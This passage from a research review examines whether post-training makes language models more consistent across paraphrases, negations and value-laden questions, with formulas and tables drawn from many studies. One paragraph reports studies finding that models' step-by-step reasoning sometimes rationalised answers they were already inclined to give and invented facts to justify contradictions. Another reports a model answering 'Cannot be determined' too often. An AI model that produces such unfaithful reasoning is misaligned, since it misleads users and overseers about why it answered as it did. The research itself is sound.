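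Better knowledge cannot explain the gains in consistency on ParaRel. The model trained on Unnatural Instructions gained 2.9 points in consistency but only 0.4 in accuracy, and Baize gained 1.9 points in consistency but lost 0.2 in accuracy. Sharpening cannot explain the gains either, because it doesn't change which answer is most likely. Tuning (or the prompts that came with it) must therefore have changed some of the models' most likely answers. Accuracy and consistency are still correlated across the ten tuned models, at 0.75, or 0.51 without Open Assistant, which has the lowest value in both.

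A more serious problem is that the base and tuned models received different kinds of prompts. The tuned models received an instruction in chat format, such as "Please finish the sentence." The base model received plain text, sometimes with words like "Everyone knows that" before the sentence. Fierro and colleagues chose the prompts that seemed most natural for each kind of model, and they acknowledge that other prompts could change the numbers. The tuned models' consistency varied less across prompts (by 0.1 to 0.8 points), but their three prompts were near-synonyms. A difference of two or three points between base and tuned models could come partly from the difference in prompts.

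ParaRel also covers a narrow range of wordings, all of them plain, encyclopedia-style statements. Both belief unification and surface uniformity predict a good score in such a familiar format.

On MMLU, every tuned model had a smaller spread than the base model, but this is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. The base model's accuracy was only six points above chance, while most of the tuned models scored 40% or more, so their spreads are hard to compare. Open Assistant, which improved accuracy least, also reduced the spread least. Even when the spread is only 0.3 points, many answers can change between wordings.

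Fierro and colleagues repeated the tests on two other pairs of models and got opposite results. FlanT5-XL was more consistent on ParaRel than its base model, T5-XL (80.1% against 75.5%), and more accurate (55.0% against 48.1%). Its MMLU spread was also smaller, at 0.3 points against 2.1. Instruction tuning made Falcon-7B worse on ParaRel, lowering its consistency from 76.2% to 72.2% and its accuracy from 63.5% to 55.0%. Its MMLU spread stayed at 3.8 points, with both versions close to guessing. Fierro and colleagues suggest that their prompts may not have suited the tuned Falcon. The large loss of accuracy fits that explanation, since brief instruction tuning is unlikely to erase so many facts, but they did not test it with other prompts.

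### Paraphrased, negated and swapped sentences

For their other test of answers, Fierro and colleagues used four tasks from BECEL, a benchmark that alters the inputs of existing classification tasks. In SNLI and RTE, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In MRPC, it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in WiC, whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The researchers first fine-tuned every model, including the base models, on each task, so the scores indicate whether instruction tuning provides a better starting point for further training. They are weak evidence about how a released assistant answers questions.

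When the researchers paraphrased the inputs, LLaMA-7B kept its answer 84.7% of the time on average, and the tuned versions kept theirs 84.8% to 89.4% of the time. BECEL negates inputs so that the correct label changes, and a consistent model should then change its answer. LLaMA-7B did so in only 42.3% of cases on average, and the tuned versions in 42.8% to 51.9%. Results for individual tasks varied much more than these averages.

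| Task | LLaMA-7B | Ten tuned versions | T5-XL | FlanT5-XL | Falcon-7B | Falcon-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 83.4% | 77.0–86.3% | 80.4% | 94.0% | 75.3% | 80.4% |
| RTE | 47.1% | 54.3–62.8% | 19.0% | 75.8% | 44.4% | 58.2% |
| MRPC | 32.1% | 23.5–50.0% | 5.9% | 79.3% | 14.8% | 12.4% |
| WiC | 6.9% | 6.7–11.9% | 5.6% | 13.2% | 6.5% | 10.8% |

(The paper's summary gives negation averages above 99% for the T5 and Falcon models. Those averages do not match its own results for the individual tasks, which appear here.)

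On RTE, all ten tuned versions of LLaMA-7B did better than the base model, but on SNLI six of them did worse. On WiC, every version of LLaMA-7B kept the same answer at least 88% of the time when the answer should have changed. Surface uniformity predicts that a model will keep favouring one answer under negation, but the base model did this too, so instruction tuning did not cause it.

FlanT5-XL improved far more than any other model. Its largest gain was on MRPC, where its negation score rose from 5.9% to 79.3% and its accuracy from 73.7% to 83.8%. Flan's training data consists of existing supervised datasets rewritten as instructions, so the model may have been trained on similar tasks before the study's own fine-tuning. The gain could therefore reflect skill at this kind of classification more than a general improvement in handling negation.

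BECEL also tests whether models change their answers when the two sentences in a pair are swapped, which does not affect the correct answer. On MRPC, eight of the ten tuned versions changed their answers after a swap more often than the base model did, and on WiC, nine did. The differences are at most about four percentage points, and the study's headline averages exclude them, but they show that a model can become more consistent under one harmless change to its input and less consistent under another.

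### How the models recall a fact

Fierro and colleagues then looked inside the networks for the source of the gains on ParaRel. They used *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), which divides factual recall into three steps. Given "Seinfeld originally aired on", the early layers first enrich the representation of the subject, so that the activations at "Seinfeld" encode many related attributes, which might include "sitcom", "comedian" and "NBC". Next, information about the relation ("originally aired on") passes to the last position, where the prediction forms. Finally, attention layers, which move information between positions, extract the attribute that fits the relation, "NBC", from those activations.

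To measure the first step, Fierro and colleagues converted the activations at the subject's last token into scores for each vocabulary item. They then counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring items occur in Wikipedia passages that mention the subject. The share was higher in all ten tuned models than in LLaMA-7B, so instruction tuning seems to improve recall of information about the subject.

They found no such improvement in the second step. In layers 3 to 8, where information about the relation was most prominent, on average the base model separated sentences with the same meaning from sentences with different meanings about as well as the tuned models did.

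For the third step, they counted how often the output of an attention layer at the last position already indicated the model's eventual answer. LLaMA-7B was among the models that extracted answers this way most often. Several tuned models, the ones with low consistency, did so less often. Across the ten tuned models, extraction correlated with ParaRel consistency at about 0.65 to 0.93 in seven of the layers from 13 to 21.

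The models trained on Open Assistant and CoT recalled more about their subjects than LLaMA-7B did, but were no more consistent. According to Fierro and colleagues, this is because tuning had weakened the models' last step, extraction. A richer representation of "Seinfeld" helps only if the extraction step picks out the same network from it for every wording. If that step sometimes fails, some of the additional attributes may be plausible wrong answers.

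The explanation is reasonable but rests on correlations among ten models. It also needs two different causes, poor recall for the base model's lower consistency and poor extraction for the least consistent tuned models. The study did not test whether altering either step changes consistency. The first measure is also weak because a word can occur near a subject on Wikipedia without being a correct answer to any question about it.

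Another internal measure also failed to predict the answers. In all ten tuned models, the last-layer representations of ParaRel paraphrases were more clearly separated from those of unrelated sentences than in LLaMA-7B. The model trained on Open Assistant also improved on this measure but had the lowest consistency of all, so a model can represent two wordings as more alike and still answer them differently. If the recall account is right, instruction tuning mainly helps a model recall facts that it already stored. That would make its factual answers more coherent, but it would not give the model a single set of commitments covering everything else.

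### Later studies disagree

More recent comparisons conflict on whether post-training makes models more or less sensitive to wording. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, examined 50 open models and found that almost every instruct or chat model was less sensitive to its prompt than its base model on the ARC science questions. By contrast, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, the July 2025 paper mentioned earlier, found that conventional instruction tuning often makes models more sensitive. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, found that the probabilities of answers about causal claims shifted far more between paraphrases in some tuned models than in their base models. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*,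 measured the same models before and after a further round of fine-tuning and found that the effect depended on model size and the wording of the training instruction.

None of these four studies used ParaRel. They also differ in their scoring, their training data, their prompts and how much tuning improved the models' accuracy. Direct experiments have shown that training data and prompt format both matter. The case that scoring and accuracy gains also matter rests mostly on comparisons between studies, although Choi tested one difference in scoring.

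### Scores that respond to confidence

*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* used the index from *POSIX*. Let x₁ to x_N be N wordings of a request, let yⱼ be the model's reply to wording xⱼ, and let Lⱼ be the length of that reply in tokens. For one request the index is

ψ = [1 ÷ (N(N − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) |log(P(yⱼ | xᵢ) ÷ P(yⱼ | xⱼ))|.

The index measures how much the probability of each reply changes when the prompt that produced it is reworded. It is zero if no probability changes, and it does not depend on whether the replies are correct. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.25 means that probabilities typically change by a factor of about 1.3 per token, and a value of 0.66 means a factor of about 1.9.

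*POSIX* compared four base models with their chat or instruct versions, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open requests from the Alpaca dataset. For each prompt, the researchers made 20 versions with a different format, 20 paraphrases and 20 versions with spelling mistakes. Each table cell gives the base model's value and then the tuned model's. Higher values mean more sensitivity.

| Model | Multiple choice, new format | Multiple choice, paraphrase | Open request, new format | Open request, paraphrase |
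|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.12 → 0.81 | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.25 → 0.66 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.11 → 1.05 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0.25 → 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.22 → 1.46 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.22 → 0.12 | 0.24 → 0.30 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.67 → 1.50 | 0.19 → 0.83 | 0.37 → 0.19 | 0.28 → 0.63 |

Tuning mostly made models less sensitive to format and more sensitive to paraphrase, especially for open-ended requests. This partly resolves the conflict with Qin and colleagues, whose main experiment changed only details such as letter case and separators in multiple-choice prompts. But they also tried paraphrases and reordered instructions on open-ended tasks, and the tuned models were again less sensitive.

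The two studies use very different scores, and sharpness probably affects them differently. Sharpening can raise the POSIX index, as noted earlier, but it can also lower it. For example, one of two possible replies might have a probability of 60% under its own wording and 40% under another. Squaring and rescaling turns these into 69% and 31%, which doubles the logarithm of their ratio. If the probabilities are 90% and 80%, they become 99% and 94%, and the logarithm shrinks by more than half. The most probable multiple-choice answer often stays the same after a paraphrase, but the exact words of the most probable 30-token reply rarely do, so sharpening is more likely to raise the index for open requests. The index also counts harmless changes of phrasing, because two replies can mean the same thing and still have very different probabilities.

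Qin and colleagues measure something further from the model's output. They break down the log-odds of the correct answer into contributions from groups of words. Their example is "He is a green hand", in which "green hand" means a beginner and neither word carries that meaning alone. For two words, the joint contribution is

I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither),

where v is the log-odds when the model can see only the words in brackets and a mask hides the other. The researchers do this for every combination of words in a question and its options, keep the contributions that matter most, and compare their sizes under two prompt formats. If a contribution is a in one format and b in the other, its relative change is |a − b| ÷ ½(|a| + |b|), which ranges from 0 for no change to 2 when the sign reverses.

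They rescale the contributions for each prompt before comparing them, so a model that became sharper only by doubling all its log-odds would get the same score. The POSIX index does not correct for sharpness. A model could therefore become more sensitive by one score and less sensitive by the other during the same training. To test this, researchers would have to compute both scores on the same models and prompts, preferably after matching the models' temperatures, and none of these studies did so.

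Qin and colleagues' more detailed results also qualify their positive finding about tuning. Their 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75, much nearer to 2 than to 0. Even when a change of format left a model's answer the same, 60% to 80% of the important contributions had reversed, more than doubled or fallen by more than half. Tuning mainly steadied the contributions from small groups of words and did little to steady those that involve many words at once. Matching answers can therefore come from quite different processing, so a stable answer may not indicate a stable belief.

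Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues' results are the clearest case of a score that mixes consistency with confidence. Their models classified sentences from medical abstracts as direct causal claims, conditional causal claims, correlations or none of these. Only two of their comparisons pair a base model with its own tuned version, Pythia with Dolly-v2 at 7 and 12 billion parameters. They measured the shift between paraphrases with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which, unlike the related Jensen-Shannon divergence, has no upper limit. From base to tuned model, it rose from 0.13 to 1.14 in the smaller pair and from 0.14 to 2.38 in the larger.

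However, all four models were guessing, with accuracy between 21% and 25% on four-option questions. The base models spread their probability almost evenly over the options, while the Dolly models were much more confident. In both versions, the option probabilities for different paraphrases of a question had almost no correlation. Tuning therefore strengthened preferences that were already unstable. Wording may not have been the main cause of the shifts, because the researchers also shuffled the options for each question, and the divergence was about as high for the original sentences as for the paraphrases. The study is good evidence that tuning can make a model overconfident, but not that it makes knowledge less consistent.

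### Training data and the training objective

Fierro and colleagues' ten models show most simply that the training data matter, because they share a base model and a training procedure, yet their ParaRel consistency ranges from 80.5% to 84.8%. A study that used only one of these datasets could have found a gain, a loss or no change in consistency.

*POSIX* also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on FLAN, a large instruction dataset with many multiple-choice questions in many formats, without training them on human preferences. Sensitivity to the format of multiple-choice questions fell from 1.12 to 0.23 for Llama-2 and from 1.22 to 0.67 for Mistral, far below the levels of the official chat versions. The models had therefore become less sensitive to a kind of variation they had seen in training.

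In the same experiment, Llama-2's sensitivity to paraphrases of open requests was 0.25 in the base model, 0.27 after tuning on FLAN and 0.66 in the official chat version. Instruction tuning therefore does not always produce the high sensitivity seen in chat models. The chat version used different instruction data from the FLAN version and was also trained on preferences, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the two.

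*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* varied the training objective instead. Conventional instruction tuning trains a model to predict only the reply, not the prompt. The paper weighted prediction errors on the prompt and the reply separately, from 0 to 1, and tried the combinations on five base models and three datasets of 1,000 to 150,000 examples. The conventional weights (0 for the prompt and 1 for the reply) gave the lowest sensitivity in only one of the 15 model-dataset pairs. Lower weights on the reply consistently reduced sensitivity.

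The researchers suspect that full weight on replies makes a model overfit to common patterns of response. Their experiment shows that the objective affects sensitivity, since the base model and the data stayed the same, but it doesn't show why. A lower weight on replies might also just make the model less sharp. The test prompts also complicate the result because they came from the Alpaca data, and one of the three training sets was a cleaned version of that data.

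Choi's experiment shows that training a model on a single phrasing of an instruction can make it less sensitive to other phrasings. Choi used models that their developers had already instruction-tuned, so the experiment cannot show how base and instruct models differ. Choi trained them to judge whether a passage answers a search query, always with the same instruction, and then measured how well they ranked passages under ten other phrasings of that instruction. Sensitivity was the standard deviation of ranking quality across the ten. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, it fell from 0.091 before training to 0.027 with a short training instruction and 0.030 with a detailed one. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it fell by more than half with either instruction.

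The 8-billion-parameter model was already steady before the extra training, with a sensitivity of 0.013. The short instruction lowered this to 0.009, and the detailed one raised it to 0.019. Neither change was statistically reliable on its own, but the difference between the two results was. Gemma-2-9B showed a similar pattern, though too weakly to be statistically reliable, and Mistral-7B did not show it. So in at least one model, the wording of a single training instruction affected how well the training carried over to other wordings.

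### Gains in accuracy

More accurate models have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves, and several results fit this explanation. Accuracy and consistency both rose in FlanT5-XL and both fell in Falcon. In Choi's smallest model, the short instruction raised average ranking quality from 0.37 to 0.52 as sensitivity fell. Qin and colleagues also found that larger models were less sensitive, so greater ability could explain part of the instruct models' advantage in that study.

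In other results, accuracy and consistency did not change together. Several versions of LLaMA-7B became more consistent on ParaRel with almost no change in accuracy. In Choi's 8-billion-parameter model, the detailed instruction raised average quality from 0.710 to 0.729 but did not make the model any steadier. Accuracy also cannot explain the shifts in the Dolly models, which were no better at the task than their base models. Accuracy probably contributes where tuning raises it a lot, as on MMLU, and matters much less where the base model already does well.

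Comparing the two versions only on questions that both get right, as described earlier, would test this directly. Elazar and colleagues provide most of the method with a separate score for facts that a model gets right in at least one wording, but Fierro and colleagues did not report that score for LLaMA-7B and its tuned versions.

### Prompt format and grading

One experiment in *POSIX* shows that adding a worked example to the prompt can change whether the base or post-trained version of a model looks more consistent. On multiple-choice questions without an example, the base version of Llama-2-7B was slightly more sensitive to paraphrase than the chat version (0.160 against 0.135). With one example, sensitivity fell to 0.035 for the base version and 0.064 for the chat version. Mistral-7B's base version was less sensitive than its post-trained version even without an example, and adding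 one widened the gap in relative terms, to 0.046 against 0.085. Further examples made little difference to either pair.

This is probably because a base model without an example has to work out from the wording what kind of text comes next, whereas a tuned model has already learned to answer questions. On the mixture-of-speakers view, the example narrows the range of plausible writers, and much of the base model's apparent inconsistency disappears. Qin and colleagues also found that a single example reduced sensitivity in all the models they tried, and that the first example had the largest effect in most of them. Some of the benefit that studies credit to instruction tuning may therefore come from knowing the format, which a base model can pick up from one example.

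Nobody has run this check on the ParaRel comparison. Fierro and colleagues gave each kind of model its own prompts and included no worked examples, so their result does not show whether LLaMA-7B would have matched its tuned versions if the prompts had included some.

The grading method can also reverse a result. Choi fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to judge whether products were relevant to a shopping query, and scored it in two ways. When the model wrote its answer freely, sensitivity rose after training from 0.012 to 0.014 or 0.017, depending on the training instruction. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels, sensitivity fell from 0.014 to 0.012 with one instruction and stayed at 0.014 with the other. Format failures cannot explain the difference, because 99.8% of the free answers were valid labels, and average accuracy was nearly the same under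 both methods. The changes are small, and Choi gives confidence intervals only for a different task, passage ranking. Still, they are a reason for caution in comparisons with base models, where format failures make results depend much more on the grading method.

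## Negated statements and logically related answers

A model that answers "yes" to every question passes any paraphrase test because its answer never changes, but it contradicts itself when asked about both a claim and its negation. A consistent model has to answer the two questions differently. Negation tests are therefore better than paraphrase tests at distinguishing belief unification from surface uniformity.

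Few studies have run this test on matched base and post-trained models. In the main study that did, post-training greatly improved the models whose base versions handled negation badly. Tests of post-trained models alone have found that contradictions remain common, even in recent commercial models.

### The conditions for negation and entailment

Let P(s) be the probability a model gives to statement s being true, and let ¬s be its negation. A coherent model satisfies

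P(s) + P(¬s) = 1.

Suppose a model biased towards "yes" gives a 95% probability of "yes" to "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and 70% to "Canberra is not the capital of Australia". The probabilities should sum to 1 but sum to 1.65, so the answers are inconsistent, although they favour the true statement. The odds of "yes" are 19 to 1 for the statement and 7 to 3 for its negation. Without the bias, these odds would multiply to 1. If the bias multiplies the odds by the same factor for every statement, their product is the square of that factor, which is therefore √(19 × 7/3), or about 6.7. Removing the bias leaves 74% for the statement and 26% for the negation, so the first answer alone would make the model seem much surer than it is.

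Sharpening the probabilities by squaring and rescaling them cannot hide this kind of bias. It turns a coherent pair of 74% and 26% into 89% and 11%, which still add up to one, but it moves the biased pair's sum further from one, from 1.65 to 1.84.

Passing the test is not enough to show knowledge. Imel and Qi (2026) point out in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* that a model that answers 50% to everything is perfectly consistent.

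Entailment gives a second condition. If A entails B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). "Canberra is the capital of Australia" entails "Canberra is in Australia", so the second statement must be at least as probable as the first. A model that always says "yes" meets this condition, because both probabilities are 100%. Negating the conclusion closes the loophole:

P(A) + P(¬B) ≤ 1.

The model that always says "yes" now scores 2. The biased model would also fail if it gave 40% to "Canberra is not in Australia", since 95% and 40% add up to 1.35.

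### Early tests of negation

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) added a negation to 42,867 fill-in-the-blank facts and tested five models, none of them post-trained. BERT-large completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and it completed "Platonism is not named after" with "Plato". In the two largest groups of facts, its top answer stayed the same after negation 45% and 54% of the time.

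They also trained a small BERT model from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. For example, if an item was good, the corpus could also include the sentence that it was not bad. The model correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had seen, but only about 20% of new ones. After fine-tuning to classify sentences as true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. Supervised training can therefore teach negation where pretraining failed, at least in a toy language, although the two scores come from different tasks.

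In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) tested models that predict text from left to right, as current chatbots do. For prompts like "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", they measured how much weight a model's top predictions gave to known wrong answers, such as "painkiller". Among the GPT-Neo models, errors grew with size. The much larger GPT-3 had an error score of 0.172, and the instruction-tuned InstructGPT did slightly worse, at 0.195.

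Instruction tuning seemed to help much more when the task was to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Accuracy rose from 27% to 64%, 36% to 55% and 53% to 77% on three datasets with an added "not". It fell from 54% to 47%, slightly below chance, on a fourth dataset, MoNLI, which tests inferences such as whether "the man does not own a dog" implies "the man does not own a mammal". Truong and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT wrongly extended the rule that a dog is a mammal to the negated case.

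Truong and colleagues call text-davinci-001 "base GPT-3", but OpenAI had already tuned it on instructions, so these figures don't compare a base model with its own post-trained version. The researchers also note that InstructGPT's undisclosed training data may have included similar tasks.

### Base models and their own post-trained versions

Laubrock provides the best matched comparison, using 748 pairs of negated statements about cities, one true and one false, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Both versions of each model received the same plain prompt, and Laubrock compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. The table converts the study's sensitivity scores into the chance that a model favours "True" more strongly for a true statement than for a false one (50% for guessing).

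| Model | Base | After SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 71% | 99% | 99% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 27% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52% | not released | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92% | not released | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | not released | 100% |

The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" to almost every negated statement, whether or not it was true. Supervised fine-tuning largely corrected this habit in both families. As described earlier, probes could distinguish true negated statements from false ones even in these base models, so the models contained information that their answers did not reflect. The answers may instead have depended on whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not", but Laubrock did not test this statement by statement. Two other base models did not have this habit, including OLMo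 3, whose midtraining already included instruction data. The Gemma results are less certain because its base models put less than a third of their probability on the two permitted answers.

These results count against the simplest form of surface uniformity, in which post-training only teaches a favourite reply, but they don't establish belief unification. The models may have learned this particular task, since the fine-tuning data contained requests to judge whether statements were true (2,685 for OLMo 2 and an estimated 2,300 for Apertus). The score is also unaffected by any overall preference for "True" or "False", so a model could rank every pair correctly and still give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to well over one.

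Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) made a looser comparison in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", so that "yes" to one required "no" to the other. Each model answered each question ten times, reasoning step by step. The researchers counted only systematic contradictions, where accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two orders and the errors matched a general preference for "yes" or "no". The rate was 3.25% for the base model Llama 3.1 70B and 2.09% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The instruct model is a later release, so post-training may not explain all of this small difference.

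No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether P(s) and P(¬s) add up to one in both the base and post-trained versions of a model. The BECEL negation scores described earlier come from models further trained on each task. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tests only base models, to exclude the effects of tuning data. The other recent studies discussed below test only post-trained models, so they can show whether contradictions remain but not whether post-training reduced them.

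### Contradictions that remain after post-training

Imel and Qi directly tested whether the probabilities that models give for a claim and its opposite add up to one. They used three small instruct models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. When they inverted a claim, they also inverted any probabilities in the prompt. In a simulated network of agents that shared their estimates, Qwen's two probabilities added up to 1.18 on average. For 48 real fact-checking claims, the average was 1.19. The average distance from one was 0.33, which is larger than the average excess because some pairs added up to less than one.

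The word "not" cannot be the only cause. In another experiment, Imel and Qi described both outcomes without negation, for example as a token being red or blue. The sums were still wrong, and the error was two to ten times as large as the change caused by an ordinary paraphrase. A paraphrase test would therefore have missed most of the incoherence. But when the prompt stated the outcome, 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs were coherent, adding up to exactly one.

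Tests with probability words show how a model biased toward answering "yes" or "no" can still get a reasonable overall score. "Ann will probably be at the party" implies that Ann might be there, but not that she certainly will. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on 14,320 questions about such inferences. They calculated accuracy separately for questions whose right answer was "yes" and those whose right answer was "no", and reported the lower figure, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero and random guessing scores 50%.

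Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%. The best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 67.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 57%. Qwen3 0.6B got 54.8% of all questions right, but its lower figure was 9.5% because it nearly always said "yes". Other models leaned towards "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also found a preference for "no" in English, whether or not the word meant disagreement. Surface uniformity predicts this preference. However, Hasan and colleagues switched off or minimised the models' reasoning, which may have made the models' results worse.

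Accuracy also depended on the form of the negation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 79% of the time when Hasan and colleagues used "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 18% of the time when they used "not correct" or "not valid". Some of these errors may be misunderstandings, because "Is it not correct that Ann might come?" can sound like a request for agreement, and a "yes" would then mean that Ann might come.

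Models can also fail to respond to negation in open-ended questions, which avoid the bias towards "yes" or "no". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added a negation to questions that eight models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. Unlike in the tests by Truong and colleagues, size helped within the Gemma 3 family, where the rate fell from 61% at 4 billion parameters to 37% at 27 billion.

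When a question was negated, models repeated their original answer more often if they had been more confident in it. This is hard to reconcile with a settled belief, because a model that firmly believes Madrid is the capital should easily rule Madrid out. Yoon and colleagues traced the failures to how the models handle negation. The models suppress the original answer and promote a favourite alternative, such as Paris, which fails when the original answer has too much support or is itself the favourite. Post-training could worsen this problem if it makes models more confident, but the study included no base models.

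The questions are also unusual, and a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a typo. Awkward wording can cause failures even without negation. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked nine instruction-tuned models for answers of an exact length. Compliance was 54.9% for a direct instruction, 33.8% for the negative instruction "Avoid using any number of words other than" the target, and 36.7% for a positive instruction that gave the number at the end.

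### What step-by-step reasoning repairs and what it adds

Writing out intermediate steps should help a model keep track of several negations. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested this with 350 families of five questions. One family starts with "Is it true that cats are mammals?" and includes the same question with two and three negations. A model passes a family only if it answers all five questions correctly, so the score combines accuracy with consistency. If its errors were independent, a model that answered each question correctly 90% of the time would pass 59% of families.

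Without reasoning or worked examples, GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but passed only 86.6% of the families. GPT-5.4-mini was just as accurate on the original questions but passed only 60.3% of the families. Its answers stayed right in 98.7% of families when the researchers put the question into the passive voice, but in only 72.4% when they replaced a rule with its contrapositive, such as changing "if it is raining, the ground is wet" to "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

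Reasoning changed which families GPT-5.4 passed, but not how many.

| Type of question | Passed without reasoning | Passed with high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |
| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
| De Morgan's laws ("not both" and "neither") | 100% | 100% |
| Several linked facts | 100% | 100% |
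| Quantifiers ("all" and "some") | 92% | 20% |

The gains were large where the model has to count negations, which is easier when it writes out the steps. The fall on quantifiers came from excessive caution. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, and Gu and Chen marked all 119 wrong. Some of these answers may reflect a stricter reading, since in modern formal logic "all A are B" doesn't imply that any A exists.

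Asking GPT-5.4 in the prompt to think step by step did not change its overall score, and doing the same with GPT-5.4-mini raised its score by only 1.4 points. Turning on GPT-5.4-mini's built-in reasoning mode raised its score from 60.3% to 85.4%. The reasoning model o4-mini scored highest, at 96.9%. Training that rewards correct reasoning may therefore improve logical consistency more than prompting a model to reason, but these comparisons do not isolate the effect of training.

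Models can also use reasoning to justify contradictory answers. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly said "no" after comparing the hemispheres. When the places were swapped, it usually said "no" again, sometimes arguing that they were too far apart for "south of" to mean anything. In other cases, models cited different release dates for the same film, which allowed them to give the same answer to both questions. Probes detected part of the preference for "yes" or "no" before the reasoning began, which suggests that models sometimes argue for an answer they were already inclined to give. Arcuschin and colleagues do not rule out that a different wording might also lead the model to recall different facts.

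GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in this systematic way on 13.5% of pairs, even though it reasoned before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate fell from 1.84% in its ordinary mode to 0.04% with an extended-thinking budget of 1,024 tokens, then rose slightly with a budget of 64,000. Some of the apparent consistency at 1,024 tokens came from the model sometimes declining to answer because it lacked information. With the larger budget, it invented reasons to say "yes" or "no" instead.

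## Questions of value and opinion

If two answers to a factual question conflict, at least one is wrong. Conflicting answers to a question such as "Is euthanasia morally acceptable?" don't prove that either is wrong, because people who know all the facts still disagree about it. In 2024, the main study to compare matched base and post-trained models on such questions found that the base models were more consistent. Much of that result may come from how the study scored uncertain answers. Two later comparisons that used other scores found the post-trained model far more consistent.

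### The comparison by Moore, Deshpande and Yang

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) used GPT-4 to list controversial and uncontroversial topics for the United States, China, Germany and Japan, write about four yes-or-no questions on each topic, and reword every question several times. This produced about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, or 3,793 questions on 180 topics without the translations. Each answer is counted as supporting or opposing its topic, so "yes" to "Do you support the concept of factory farming?" counts as opposing animal rights.

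The matched pairs were the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, at 70 billion parameters, and of Yi, at 34 billion. The researchers read the probabilities the models assigned to the option letters and shuffled the order of the options. For comparison, they had 84 people each answer several related questions about a single topic, and another 81 each answer every paraphrase of the questions they received.

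To score more than two answers at once, Moore and colleagues extended the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P₁ to Pₙ be a model's answer distributions for n related questions. Their centroid, C, is the distribution with the lowest average divergence from all of them, and the score is the average distance from it:

D = (1/n) Σᵢ d(C, Pᵢ).

With two possible answers, the worst case is complete support on half the questions and complete opposition on the other half. The centroid is then 50–50, and every answer is equally far from it, which gives a maximum of about 0.46. Adding "neutral" as a third answer raises the maximum to about 0.56. Both figures match the square root of the divergence calculated with natural logarithms. For two answers, the divergence between a completely certain answer and a 50–50 centroid is 0.216, and its square root is 0.46.

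Topic inconsistency on American questions in English was as follows.

| | Average | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, chat | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

The chat version was about 60% more inconsistent than the base version, and its results varied much more by topic. Its inconsistency score was about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, compared with about 0.2 and 0.1 for the base version. People's consistency varied by topic in a similar way. In the other pairs, the base version was also more consistent across related questions. The same was true across paraphrases, except that Llama 3's chat version was more consistent than its base version.

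### Uncertain answers and the divergence score

Divergence favours flat distributions, as explained earlier, and the effect is large on this scale. Suppose a model supports a topic on half the questions and opposes it on the other half, with the same confidence each time.

| Probability of the favourite answer | Score when the favourite reverses on half the questions |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.07 |
| 67% | 0.12 |
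| 77% | 0.20 |
| 98% | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.46 |

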